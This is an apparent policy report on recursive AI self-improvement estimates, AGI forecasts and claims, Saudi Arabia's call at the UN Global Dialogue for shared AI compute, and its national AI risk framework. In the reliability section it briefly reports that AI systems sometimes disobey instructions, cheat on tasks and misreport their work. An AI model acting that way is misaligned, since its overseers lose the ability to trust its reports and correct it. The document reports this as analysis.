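So d is the gain from extra AI researchers minus the growing difficulty of new ideas. Every time software doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^d, and the next doubling takes 2^(−d) times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results are:

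| d | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Level after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | Infinite, after only 41 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 1,024 times the start |
| −0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | About 26 times the start |

Small differences in d therefore separate the slow scenarios from the fast ones. By the time the equation gives an infinite result, it no longer describes anything real. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traced the infinite result partly to the assumption that improvements feed back instantly. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before using it for research. Ord showed that if this cycle has a minimum length, software can't become infinitely good by any date, however large each improvement is.

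Growth could still be faster than exponential, which would be enough to cause trouble for a government. But its speed depends heavily on the length of each cycle. Training a leading model can take three months or more, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) noted in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* At three months a cycle, there could be only four generations a year. Companies can also improve a model after its main training, which is quicker, but nobody knows how much they can improve it this way.

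### Estimates of d

Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic and academics such as Yoshua Bengio, put d at 0.39. They got this by averaging earlier estimates for three areas of AI research, which gave 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the one before. If progress started at a doubling every 4.5 months, it would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

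The estimate is very uncertain. Progress accelerates when λ divided by β is above 1, and the 90% intervals for that ratio in the three areas are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The first two include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

The figure of 1.40 for λ is also odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 1 and the ratio of λ to β is right, d falls to about 0.28, and the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17.

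Estimates of software progress could be too high or too low. Companies' compute grew quickly throughout the period, so researchers may have credited software with gains that depended on bigger computers. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make progress look slower than it was.

A single value for d also treats the number and the quality of AI researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year students could do the work of one outstanding scientist. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the two. In this model, AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, or people become the bottleneck. The compute AI needs for each task it can already do must also fall fast enough, or a company has to spread a fixed amount of compute over more and more work.

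Tadepalli expressed each condition as a return on research that has to exceed 1. The estimated return was 3.45 for taking over tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns were above 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warned that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence. It does suggest that current data can't settle the question. Better measurements of efficiency would help most, since that input accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the others combined.

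Neither calculation accounts for a shortage of compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether extra research labour can make up for scarce compute. They found that it largely can in one version of their model, but hardly can in another, where experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If the second version is right, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computers, and a positive d would not be enough for an intelligence explosion.

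These estimates mostly describe what would happen once AI does most or all of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself now. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They roughly calculated that each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself, but that each point has raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents.

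On the same figures, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. Each point makes research 9% more productive, so the doubling makes it about 1.5 times as productive. Research would need to become nearly twice as productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. AI is therefore speeding up AI research, but not yet enough for the feedback loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also saw signs that the loop is getting stronger.

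### How much of the research AI already does

AI's share of coding has risen much faster than the pace of research. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few per cent of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Yet Anthropic did not believe that month that AI had doubled the speed of its research, Benzinga (2026) reported. The company was less sure of this than before, because its models had begun to reach the maximum scores on its tests.

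METR (2026) suggested several reasons why research may not speed up as much as code output grows. AI may use more lines than a person would for the same job. It may also write a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before, worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. Research also needs compute as well as labour, so METR roughly guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for the overall pace to double.

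Some of the evidence concerns how well AI does research. In one experiment, Anthropic's agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents ran for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute. The problem had a clear numerical score, which suits AI particularly well, so the result may not carry over to vaguer problems. The improvement was smaller at choosing what to do next, which is closer to ordinary research. Claude's success rate against a human researcher on that task rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

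OpenAI's figures suggest the same. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of compute a day to run AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, experiments per active researcher also reached a record that month, but OpenAI linked this to more compute as well as wider use of its coding agent. AI therefore doesn't explain the whole increase, and more experiments don't always mean more discoveries. OpenAI also acknowledged that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, which is one reason a company or a government might slow down on purpose.

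### Mathematics, reliability and hardware

The best evidence for a fast path comes from mathematics. In 2026 AI produced a proof in the proof-checking language Lean of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed of quantum computers. OpenAI used AI to construct a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Genewein and colleagues list both results, along with hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch.

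AI can improve quickly at mathematics because a computer can check proofs, so a system can practise with fast, reliable feedback. In biology, feedback often requires slow and expensive experiments. AI research falls between the two but is probably closer to mathematics, since agents can test many software changes within hours. AI may therefore speed up AI research well before it has a similar effect on medicine.

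AI systems' reliability has lagged behind their peak ability. Chan and colleagues noted that these systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misreport their work. GPT-6 Astra also fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

The gap can be large on long software tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026, could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. That figure comes from METR, whose usual standard is success half the time. At 80% success, the same model could only complete tasks that take a person about three hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Even a system that fails one time in five needs somebody to check its work, so when AI can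 take over whole jobs may depend more on reliability than on peak ability.

Hardware could also slow the fast path. The trends in *From AGI to ASI* imply that better chips and extra spending together multiply computing capacity nearly fourfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues warned that limits on power, capital or wider economic growth could slow this growth. Adding chips also helps less as models grow, because the chips can spend more of their time moving data instead of calculating. If hardware progress slows, the value of d will matter more, because software will be the main source of progress left. But software progress might slow too, since better algorithms have so far depended on growing compute.

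### What experts and forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The panel includes experts (AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists) and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The institute asked them about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The respondents included 264 people who had also taken part in the first survey, in the summer of 2025.

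Under LEAP's demanding definition of AGI, a commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Respondents estimated the probability that more than half of the panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year this would happen if it did.

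| | Chance before 2100 | Median year, if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 2047 |

Again assuming that AGI happens, experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065. The 2050 date depends on the same assumption, so their answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and the chance doesn't pass 50% until the late 2050s.

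Another weakness of the wording is that the AGI question asks for the probability that panellists will agree, so some respondents may have added a few years to allow time for their colleagues to be persuaded. The question does avoid a mistake in an earlier survey by asking for a probability directly. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected that the institute had asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario and then reported the answers as probabilities.

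Some of the panel's nearer forecasts now look cautious. The median expert in Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) gave a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. About a year after the forecast, OpenAI produced a proof for one of them, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations.

Experts in the 2026 survey expected AI to be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed. The median expert gave AI a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. The length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, according to METR figures that Tadepalli used, and at that rate it would reach eight hours in November 2026.

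This doesn't prove that 2050 is too late for AGI. Epoch AI, a research group, found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had predicted progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about how soon AI with high scores will do whole jobs. But the experts answered before the autumn's results in mathematics, and in both of these cases progress came early in the forecast period, so a government has good reason to take dates well before 2050 seriously.

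### Claims that AGI has arrived

Some people in the industry say AGI has already arrived, ahead of these dates. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said so twice in 2026. In March, he pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot (2026). On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he wrote that "AGI has arrived" in reply to a post from the head of the company that built OpenAI's campus. Nvidia had supplied the chips. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told reporters at the launch that he thought the company had reached AGI, but The Next Web (2026) noted that OpenAI's launch posts did not use the term.

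Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* agreed that Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but accepted that a low level of AGI had arrived. Forrester argued that critics such as Marcus keep raising the standard for AGI towards superintelligence.

Some of the evidence AGI Society collected when checking the claims is impressive. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, although the organisation that runs the test cautions that even a top score would not prove AGI. OpenAI also reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems. But Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The Navier–Stokes proof does not count directly in Astra's favour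 either, because a more capable internal model found it and Astra helped to formalise and verify it.

Given these scores, Astra probably doesn't meet LEAP's definition, which requires better work than 90% of professionals across nearly every task in every desk job. This is an inference, since test scores don't correspond neatly to occupations. A method that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in March 2026 may allow a more direct comparison. They would measure systems on ten mental faculties, including perception, memory and social cognition, and compare them with people, as Fortune (2026) reported. The results could show a system far ahead of people in reasoning and behind them in perception. A government would learn more about what the system can do from those results than from a yes or no on AGI.

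## The Saudi call for partnership and the gaps it names

American and Chinese companies make almost all of the AI systems whose progress forecasters try to predict. At the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July 2026, the Saudi communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, objected to this concentration. He said that two countries hold 90% of the world's computing power for AI, and asked whether the UN accepted that future for its more than 190 members. He spoke in the plenary for ministers and heads of delegation. Its theme was harnessing the benefits of AI for all, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

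The two main accounts of the speech differ. In the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript whose wording is only approximate, Alswaha gives the 90% figure and says Saudi Arabia aims to reach 6 gigawatts, presumably of data centres, while the world will need more than 80. In the official English version, MCIT left out both numbers and gave more space to language models and to the country's position between East and West.

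### What Saudi Arabia offered and asked for

| Saudi statement | Amount or date | What other countries would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Reach 6 gigawatts of capacity | 6 gigawatts, within about a decade | Not stated |
| Develop language models for a broad part of the world's population | None | Models, on terms not stated |
| Help people get advanced AI, partly through the Digital Cooperation Organization | More than a billion people, no date | Not stated |
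| Connect East with West and North with South | None | Not stated |

The plan to build 6 gigawatts of capacity in Saudi Arabia comes closest to a concrete commitment. The goal of access for a billion people has no deadline, and MCIT did not explain what would count as access. Asharq Al-Awsat also reported a broader commitment of resources, digital capacity and partnerships, but neither account of the speech gives an amount for it.

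Alswaha asked other governments for recognition more than for resources. According to MCIT, he wanted countries to recognise access to AI as a human right. In the UN transcript, he asked them to declare AI an "existential necessity". The difference may come from the interpreter, but it matters because a right gives governments duties to the people who hold it, and declaring something a necessity does not. He did not ask the United States or China to give up chips, models or money in either account.

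He also said that ten years earlier the UN had declared the internet essential, and that countries had then failed collectively. He probably meant a 2016 resolution of the Human Rights Council, which did not oblige any government to connect anyone. Some 2.2 billion people are still offline. His example suggests that a declaration about AI would achieve little unless somebody also paid for access.

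Alswaha met ministers from Qatar, Pakistan, Costa Rica and Barbados that week to explore "prospects for partnership", according to MCIT's *Communications Minister Holds Bilateral Meetings in Geneva* (2026), which mentions no signed agreement. Okaz reported that SDAIA's president, Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, attended the speech. He also met the head of the International Labour Organization, a World Bank vice-president and Germany's digital minister, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA President Highlights Saudi Leadership in Responsible AI Governance During Geneva Meetings*.

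The week did produce one finished item, a guidebook on ethical AI. The Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that Saudi Arabia helped found, launched it, according to RNA News' *DCO, SDAIA and ICAIRE Convene High-Level Session* (2026). ICAIRE is the International Center for AI Research and Ethics, a Riyadh institute under UNESCO's patronage. A guidebook may help a ministry write rules, but it does not relieve the shortage of computing power that Alswaha had complained about.

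### Compute

Alswaha's 90% figure matches the estimate in the United Nations scientific panel's preliminary report. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. If the other 191 UN members shared the remaining 10% equally, each would have about 0.05%, roughly 1/1,400 of the American share. Because the estimate covers only the largest machines, it shows who can train leading models better than it shows who can run them.

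The gap tends to sustain itself because only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, and income from one model helps pay for the next. A small number of countries also control critical inputs for AI chips, so money alone may not be enough. Investment is also very uneven. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, told the Dialogue that Latin America and the Caribbean, with more than 660 million people, had attracted 1% of global investment in AI. The region has about 8% of the world's population.

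Countries can share compute without moving hardware, since users can reach a data centre over the internet, but they need to agree on what the compute is for. A hospital in another country can use it for inference, which means running a finished model. Researchers there can use it to train their own models, which requires many chips to work together for weeks or months.

Saudi Arabia has so far promoted its capacity for inference, which means running trained models. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) includes a Saudi account of a low-cost inference node, built with the oil company Aramco, that serves "70% of Asia, Europe, and Africa". It is unclear whether this means 70% of the people or of the territory, and either way, people within reach of a server don't necessarily use it.

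If Saudi Arabia reached 6 gigawatts when the world had 80, it would hold 7.5% of the total. It would then be a substantial third holder after the two largest, but a country such as Lesotho would be no better off unless it could use the Saudi machines at a price it could afford.

### Languages, data and skills

AI systems work less well in some languages than in others because they learn from existing text, and the largest collections reflect dominant languages and viewpoints. Even languages with many speakers can have this problem. Portugal's minister, who put the number of Portuguese speakers at almost 300 million, told the Dialogue that his country had launched Amália, the first open language model built specifically for European Portuguese.

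Lesotho's deputy prime minister said that many African countries have plenty of data, but that it is scattered and not ready for AI. Sharing in this case means paying people to digitise, label and license records. Federated computing can help when records are too sensitive to hand over. For example, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' files and sends only the changes to the model to a central computer, which combines them.

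Saudi Arabia probably has most to offer in Arabic language models. A good one would be useful in more than twenty countries and would cost little more to develop for all of them than for one. But MCIT justified the promise of language models by describing the kingdom as the heart of the Arab and Islamic worlds, and most Muslims are not native speakers of Arabic. Serving them would also require good Indonesian, Urdu, Bengali, Turkish and Persian, among other languages, and Saudi Arabia has no special advantage in those.

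Many small projects are trying to address the shortage of skills. At *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a United Nations session on the second day, UNESCO's representative said that 66 UN entities run 623 initiatives to build countries' AI capacity. Only 87 of them involve more than one entity. The initiatives have produced 508 AI tools and 498 research products, but she counted only 152 under training and the reporting of outcomes. The UN therefore knows much less about whether people have gained new skills than about what it has produced.

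Skills are scarce partly because specialists go where the computers and salaries are. Fellowships abroad can worsen the shortage if the fellows don't return. The G77 and China, the main group of developing countries at the UN, asked the Dialogue to move "beyond isolated training activities" and support universities, research centres and regulators, which would give trained people somewhere to work.

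Saudi Arabia had already taken up this subject in September 2025, when it held an event in New York with Kenya and ICAIRE to promote a global network for AI capacity-building, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event* (2025). The event built on a report by the UN secretary-general on voluntary ways to fund such work.

### Access to models and a voice in the rules

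More than a billion people, roughly one in eight, use conversational AI each week. Use is far lower in poorer countries. The United Arab Emirates' AI minister put the rate in his country at 70%. People without internet access cannot use these systems.

Part of this gap should shrink without any partnership, because today's AI will keep getting cheaper to run. But the UN panel noted that some developers have begun to restrict their newest models when those models exceed the developers' own risk thresholds. A foreign government might therefore be unable to get a restricted model at any price.

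A model's owner can share it in two main ways. The owner can host it and let others send it requests, which is easy for users but leaves the owner free to raise the price or cut off the service. Or the owner can release it as an open-weight model, which users with enough hardware can run themselves. China's industry minister promoted open-weight models in Geneva and credited Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Qwen with making AI cheaper to adopt. Alswaha did not say which kind of access should be a human right.

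The last gap concerns who makes the rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the Dialogue gave "every country a seat at the table", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants attended. Attendance was very broad for a first meeting, but the forum can't bind anyone, and the countries and companies that make chips and models currently set the rules that matter most.

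A seat is also of limited use to a government that cannot assess what it is told. Arab News' *Global South excluded from AI governance, UN warns* (2026) reported that the UN panel had found the Global South largely shut out of both developing and governing AI. But according to the panel's own summary, most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the expertise to assess the most capable models and depend on systems they can't build, inspect or fully adapt. Even a rich country that buys a lot of AI may therefore have to rely on a foreign company's assurance that a model is safe.

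Saudi Arabia's position on the rules is cautious. Its ambassador to the UN, Abdulaziz Alwasil, said in New York that member states should play a central role in any arrangements and that each has a sovereign right to make national policy, Al Riyadh Daily reported. That principle would protect smaller countries from rules that others wrote for them, but the United States and China could also use it to refuse any common rule they disliked.

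### From Geneva to Riyadh, and back to the UN

SDAIA and UNESCO held the next large meeting, the fourth UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Delegations Arrive in Riyadh for UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* (2026). Okaz (2026) reported that Al-Ghamdi had invited officials to it while in Geneva. The forum was meant to turn ethical principles into policies that governments could carry out. Al-Eqtisadiah's *194 دولة تجتمع في الرياض لتحويل مبادئ الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى سياسات* (2026) said beforehand that 194 countries would meet there. UNESCO has 194 member states, so this was probably the number of members, not delegations.

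Hassan (2026), in *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum*, reported that Al-Ghamdi urged countries to "turn shared principles into action" at the opening ceremony on 15 September. That evening, Al-Yaum carried a joint statement from the forum's organisers, Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE, calling for more international cooperation to make AI ethical, safe and sustainable. The organisers issued it with two days of the meeting left, so it is not an agreement among the countries that attended. After the forum, ICAIRE said that hosting it had confirmed Riyadh's standing in AI governance, according to Hassan (2026), in *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing*. That claim is about reputation and does not address whether any country's access to AI had improved.

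Saudi Arabia has carried out the parts of its programme that consist of institutions and meetings, since ICAIRE exists and the Riyadh forum took place. The Aramco node may count as a third example if it works as described, though it predates the Geneva call. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that Saudi Arabia has given another country money, chips or reserved computing time because of what Alswaha said in July.

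The UN's own next steps are uncertain. On 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The Dialogue's second session, in New York in May 2027, is about halfway to that deadline and is the last that the General Assembly has authorised (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

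A few days after his appeal, Akhbaar24 reported a Saudi statement supporting human oversight, transparency and international cooperation on AI. All three would fit into such a framework, but it is much easier to support them in general than to accept an outside inspector.

### Whether partnership can close the gaps

The case for partnership is strongest for things that many countries can use at once. A collection of Urdu text costs the same to make whether one country uses it or ten. If one government tests a model and finds a dangerous flaw, every other government can use the result. Even a supercomputer, which only so many people can use at a time, is less likely to sit idle if several countries share it. Qatar's minister added in Geneva that the dangers of insecure models cross borders, so a country that can test AI properly also protects its neighbours.

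Saudi Arabia has a commercial reason to make this case. A country with 6 gigawatts of data centres would want foreign customers, and Alswaha closed by calling the kingdom the "partner of choice", as a supplier might. The offer may still be a good one, because a supplier with customers has a reason to keep the service running after diplomats have lost interest. But the poorest countries could not pay commercial prices without subsidies, and Alswaha did not say who would provide them.

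Several governments in Geneva doubted that voluntary promises would be enough. Algeria's minister said that principles need mechanisms and measurable progress, and Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, wanted binding international rules where voluntary ones fall short. But the G77 asked for "voluntary" financing, presumably because it did not expect rich countries to accept an obligation.

A voluntary pledge can still be useful if outsiders can check it. Suppose Saudi Arabia promised to reserve 1% of its 6 gigawatts for researchers in low-income countries by 2030. That would be 60 megawatts, enough for about 30,000 advanced chips if each used 2 kilowatts including cooling. Anyone could see whether Saudi Arabia had kept the promise, even though nobody could enforce it. The statements in Geneva and Riyadh contain nothing outsiders could check this way.

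The leading AI powers also need the UN less than other countries do. A White House adviser spoke for the United States in Geneva, and Washington preferred to work through Pax Silica, its own partnership on chip and mineral supply, which had 24 signatories after a June summit. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. In September, the United States and China also agreed to hold a bilateral dialogue on AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

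Direct talks between the two countries may be the quickest way to prevent an accident or a race between them, which would benefit the rest of the world, but they are unlikely to produce cheap compute for Barbados. Smaller countries can take part in more than one forum. Costa Rica joined Pax Silica in June and was discussing AI with Saudi Arabia less than two weeks later. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) see the Dialogue as a rare opportunity as other avenues for cooperation shrink. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, some participants agreed that the Dialogue gave governments in the Global South their first real chance to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract.

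The most serious objection is that wider access could spread dangerous abilities. The UN panel warned that advanced AI may let novices do harm in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. The British government's Open Frontier scenario describes a similar danger.

This objection applies more strongly to some kinds of sharing than others. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. A hosted model carries less risk because its operator can watch for misuse and block accounts, although users depend on the operator. Sharing language data or training regulators adds little danger. A sensible partnership could therefore share data, training and hosted access generously, and publish the weights of the most capable models only after careful testing.

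Most governments do not have people who know how to do that testing. Tanner and colleagues noted that in the consultations before Geneva, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Teaching officials to evaluate AI models would serve both aims. It would also cost far less than a data centre, and Saudi Arabia could start through ICAIRE without waiting for a UN agreement.

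## What Saudi Arabia has done to prepare

On 14 July 2026, six days after Asharq Al-Awsat reported on the AGI study, SDAIA launched a National AI Risk Management Framework. Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) described it as a guide for government and private bodies on using AI safely and responsibly. The timing is probably a coincidence, because the law firm Gowling WLG dates the document to April in *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*.

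### The national risk framework

The framework applies to public and private organisations that develop, operate or use AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework*. It focuses on high-impact systems, which Gowling WLG says include general-purpose models such as large language models. SDAIA divides the work into four phases, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia launches national AI risk framework*. Gowling WLG counts five because it separates identifying risks from assessing them.

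If a ministry wants an AI agent to decide applications for housing aid, officials first write down what the agent may do, what data it reads, how much it may decide alone and where a person must check its work. They also choose which changes, such as a new version of the model, will require another assessment.

Next they look for risks in seven categories:

- bias, discrimination and harm
- privacy and security
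- misinformation
- deliberate misuse, such as fraud or spying
- over-reliance on AI or loss of human control
- social, economic and environmental effects
- unreliable or unintended behaviour

Officials rate the likelihood of each risk from 1 to 4: rare (below 1% a year), unlikely (1–10%), likely (10–50%) or near-certain (50% or more). They rate its impact as low, medium, high or catastrophic, also from 1 to 4, and multiply the two numbers. A result of 1 or 2 is low, 3 to 6 medium, 8 to 12 high and 16 catastrophic. The ministry's ratings might look like this:

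| Risk | Before safeguards | Safeguard | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrongly refuses many eligible families | Likely × high = 9 | An official decides every refusal | Unlikely × high = 6 |
| Staff approve its decisions without reading them | Near-certain × medium = 8 | Managers insert test cases with known errors | Likely × medium = 6 |
| An attacker tricks it into leaking thousands of personal files | Unlikely × catastrophic = 8 | The agent can open only one applicant's file at a time | Unlikely × medium = 4 |

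Here the ministry mitigates all three risks. It could also avoid a risk by dropping part of the project, transfer some of the risk through a contract or insurance, or accept it within agreed limits. Each safeguard needs an owner, a deadline and a measure of success. Officials then decide whether to approve the agent, launch it with conditions, limit it or stop it. After launch, they track the agent's errors and fairness against set warning levels, investigate incidents and repeat the assessment when something changes.

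In SDAIA's own worked example, which has much lower stakes, a language model helps staff draft internal reports from non-sensitive material, and a person reviews everything it writes. SDAIA still found eight risks and rated them all medium.

The scoring works less well for the risks that people associate with AGI. A rare catastrophe scores 1 × 4 = 4, the same medium score as a near-certain nuisance. A near-certain event is over 50 times as likely as a rare one, but its likelihood rating is only four times as high. A catastrophe with a 0.9% chance each year also has an almost 9% chance of happening within ten years. SDAIA counts uncertainty about a model's behaviour as part of risk, but the formula has no term for it. An organisation can set a stricter limit and refuse any catastrophic risk whatever its score, which would be wise for a very capable system.

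### Whether the framework binds anyone

The framework is probably not binding by itself. Akhbaar24 called it a guidance reference. According to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, the country has no law specific to AI and has announced no plan to pass one. A draft "AI Hub Law" from 2025, which had not passed, would mainly let foreign bodies store data in the country under their own laws.

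An earlier draft of the framework seems to have been stricter. The International Trade Administration's *Saudi Arabia ICT*, a US government note for exporters, reported that the draft outlined compliance requirements for developers and organisations that deploy AI. Digital Policy Alert still classes the final version as a testing requirement, but Gowling WLG found no model-testing rules in it.

Although the framework is guidance, Gowling WLG expects it to influence later decisions on enforcement and liability, since a regulator could ask a company why it had ignored the national method. SDAIA has presented the framework to more than 150 specialists from 45 organisations, according to the Saudi Press Agency's *SDAIA Showcases National AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

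Gowling WLG's detailed account of the framework does not mention AGI. Several of the dangers it lists would be relevant to AGI, including loss of human control, risks from several systems working together, and large models that develop unexpected abilities. But the framework has no performance benchmarks, so no fixed level of ability would require a developer to stop or call in the government.

The method also suits an organisation that is responsible for one system at a time. The housing ministry can restrict its agent, but if the underlying model comes from abroad, the ministry can't inspect how the developer trained it. SDAIA recognises this as a third-party risk.

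Rules for agents may come from the country's cybersecurity regulator, the National Cybersecurity Authority, which consulted on its draft *AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* until 5 August 2026. The draft includes a section defining agentic AI. Security rules could limit what an agent can access, which would help if a system behaved unexpectedly, however capable it was.

### A national AGI by 2050

In 2025 the Research, Development and Innovation Authority (RDIA), which sets the country's research agenda, announced that it aims to develop "aligned" AGI by 2050. Aligned AI does what people actually want from it. RDIA's acting head, Mohammed Alotaibi, presented the goal at LEAP, a Riyadh technology conference unrelated to the forecasting panel of the same name, according to Middle East AI News' *AGI by 2050 tops Saudi R&D goals*. The goal was one of three "moonshots", along with five AI-powered cities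 by 2040 and a large, fault-tolerant quantum computer by 2045.

The press did not report the dates in SDAIA's July study, so nobody outside SDAIA can yet compare the study's pace with 2050. That year falls within the later range, 2040 to 2060, that some experts gave in SDAIA's earlier study. It is also the median year that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave in 2026, assuming AGI arrives at all. Those 2026 forecasts were for the first AGI anywhere in the world, so Saudi Arabia would need to be among the leaders or catch up very quickly to build its own by 2050.

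If AGI comes by 2030, as other experts in SDAIA's earlier study expected, a Saudi AGI in 2050 would be twenty years behind. AGI might not be hard to build by then, since AI work keeps getting cheaper. The harder problem for Saudi Arabia would be the years when foreign companies had AGI and it did not.

RDIA put the AGI moonshot five years after the quantum computer, which suggests that it expected slow progress. In a fast scenario, AGI would come first and help design the quantum computer. RDIA could make the AGI aim more useful by defining "national". Saudi Arabia would have very different degrees of control over a model that its researchers train from scratch, a foreign open-weight model that they adapt, and a model that the state pays a foreign company to build.

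### Data centres planned and running

Saudi Arabia is building AI mainly through Humain, a company that the Public Investment Fund, the country's sovereign wealth fund, set up in May 2025. Humain aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to Hancock's (2026) Fortune article *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*. The 2034 target matches the 6 gigawatts that Alswaha mentioned in Geneva.

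Far less capacity is running. All the country's data centres, including those not used for AI, had a total of 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 in 2021. There appears to be no public figure for Humain's own operating capacity. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, had expected sites in Riyadh and Dammam to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 megawatts each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi's Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025).

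Humain's newer projects are at different stages. The trade publication MEED covered three of them in *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026), *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) and *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026), and EconoTimes covered another in *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

| Project or total | Size | Stage in 2026 |
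|---|---|---|
| All Saudi data centres | 467 megawatts | Running in the first quarter |
| Oxagon campus, on the Red Sea | 1.5 gigawatts | Builders had started on the first 100 megawatts by September |
| Expansion with Nvidia | Up to 84 megawatts, about 27,000 GPUs (AI chips) | Installation due to start in the fourth quarter and continue in 2027 |
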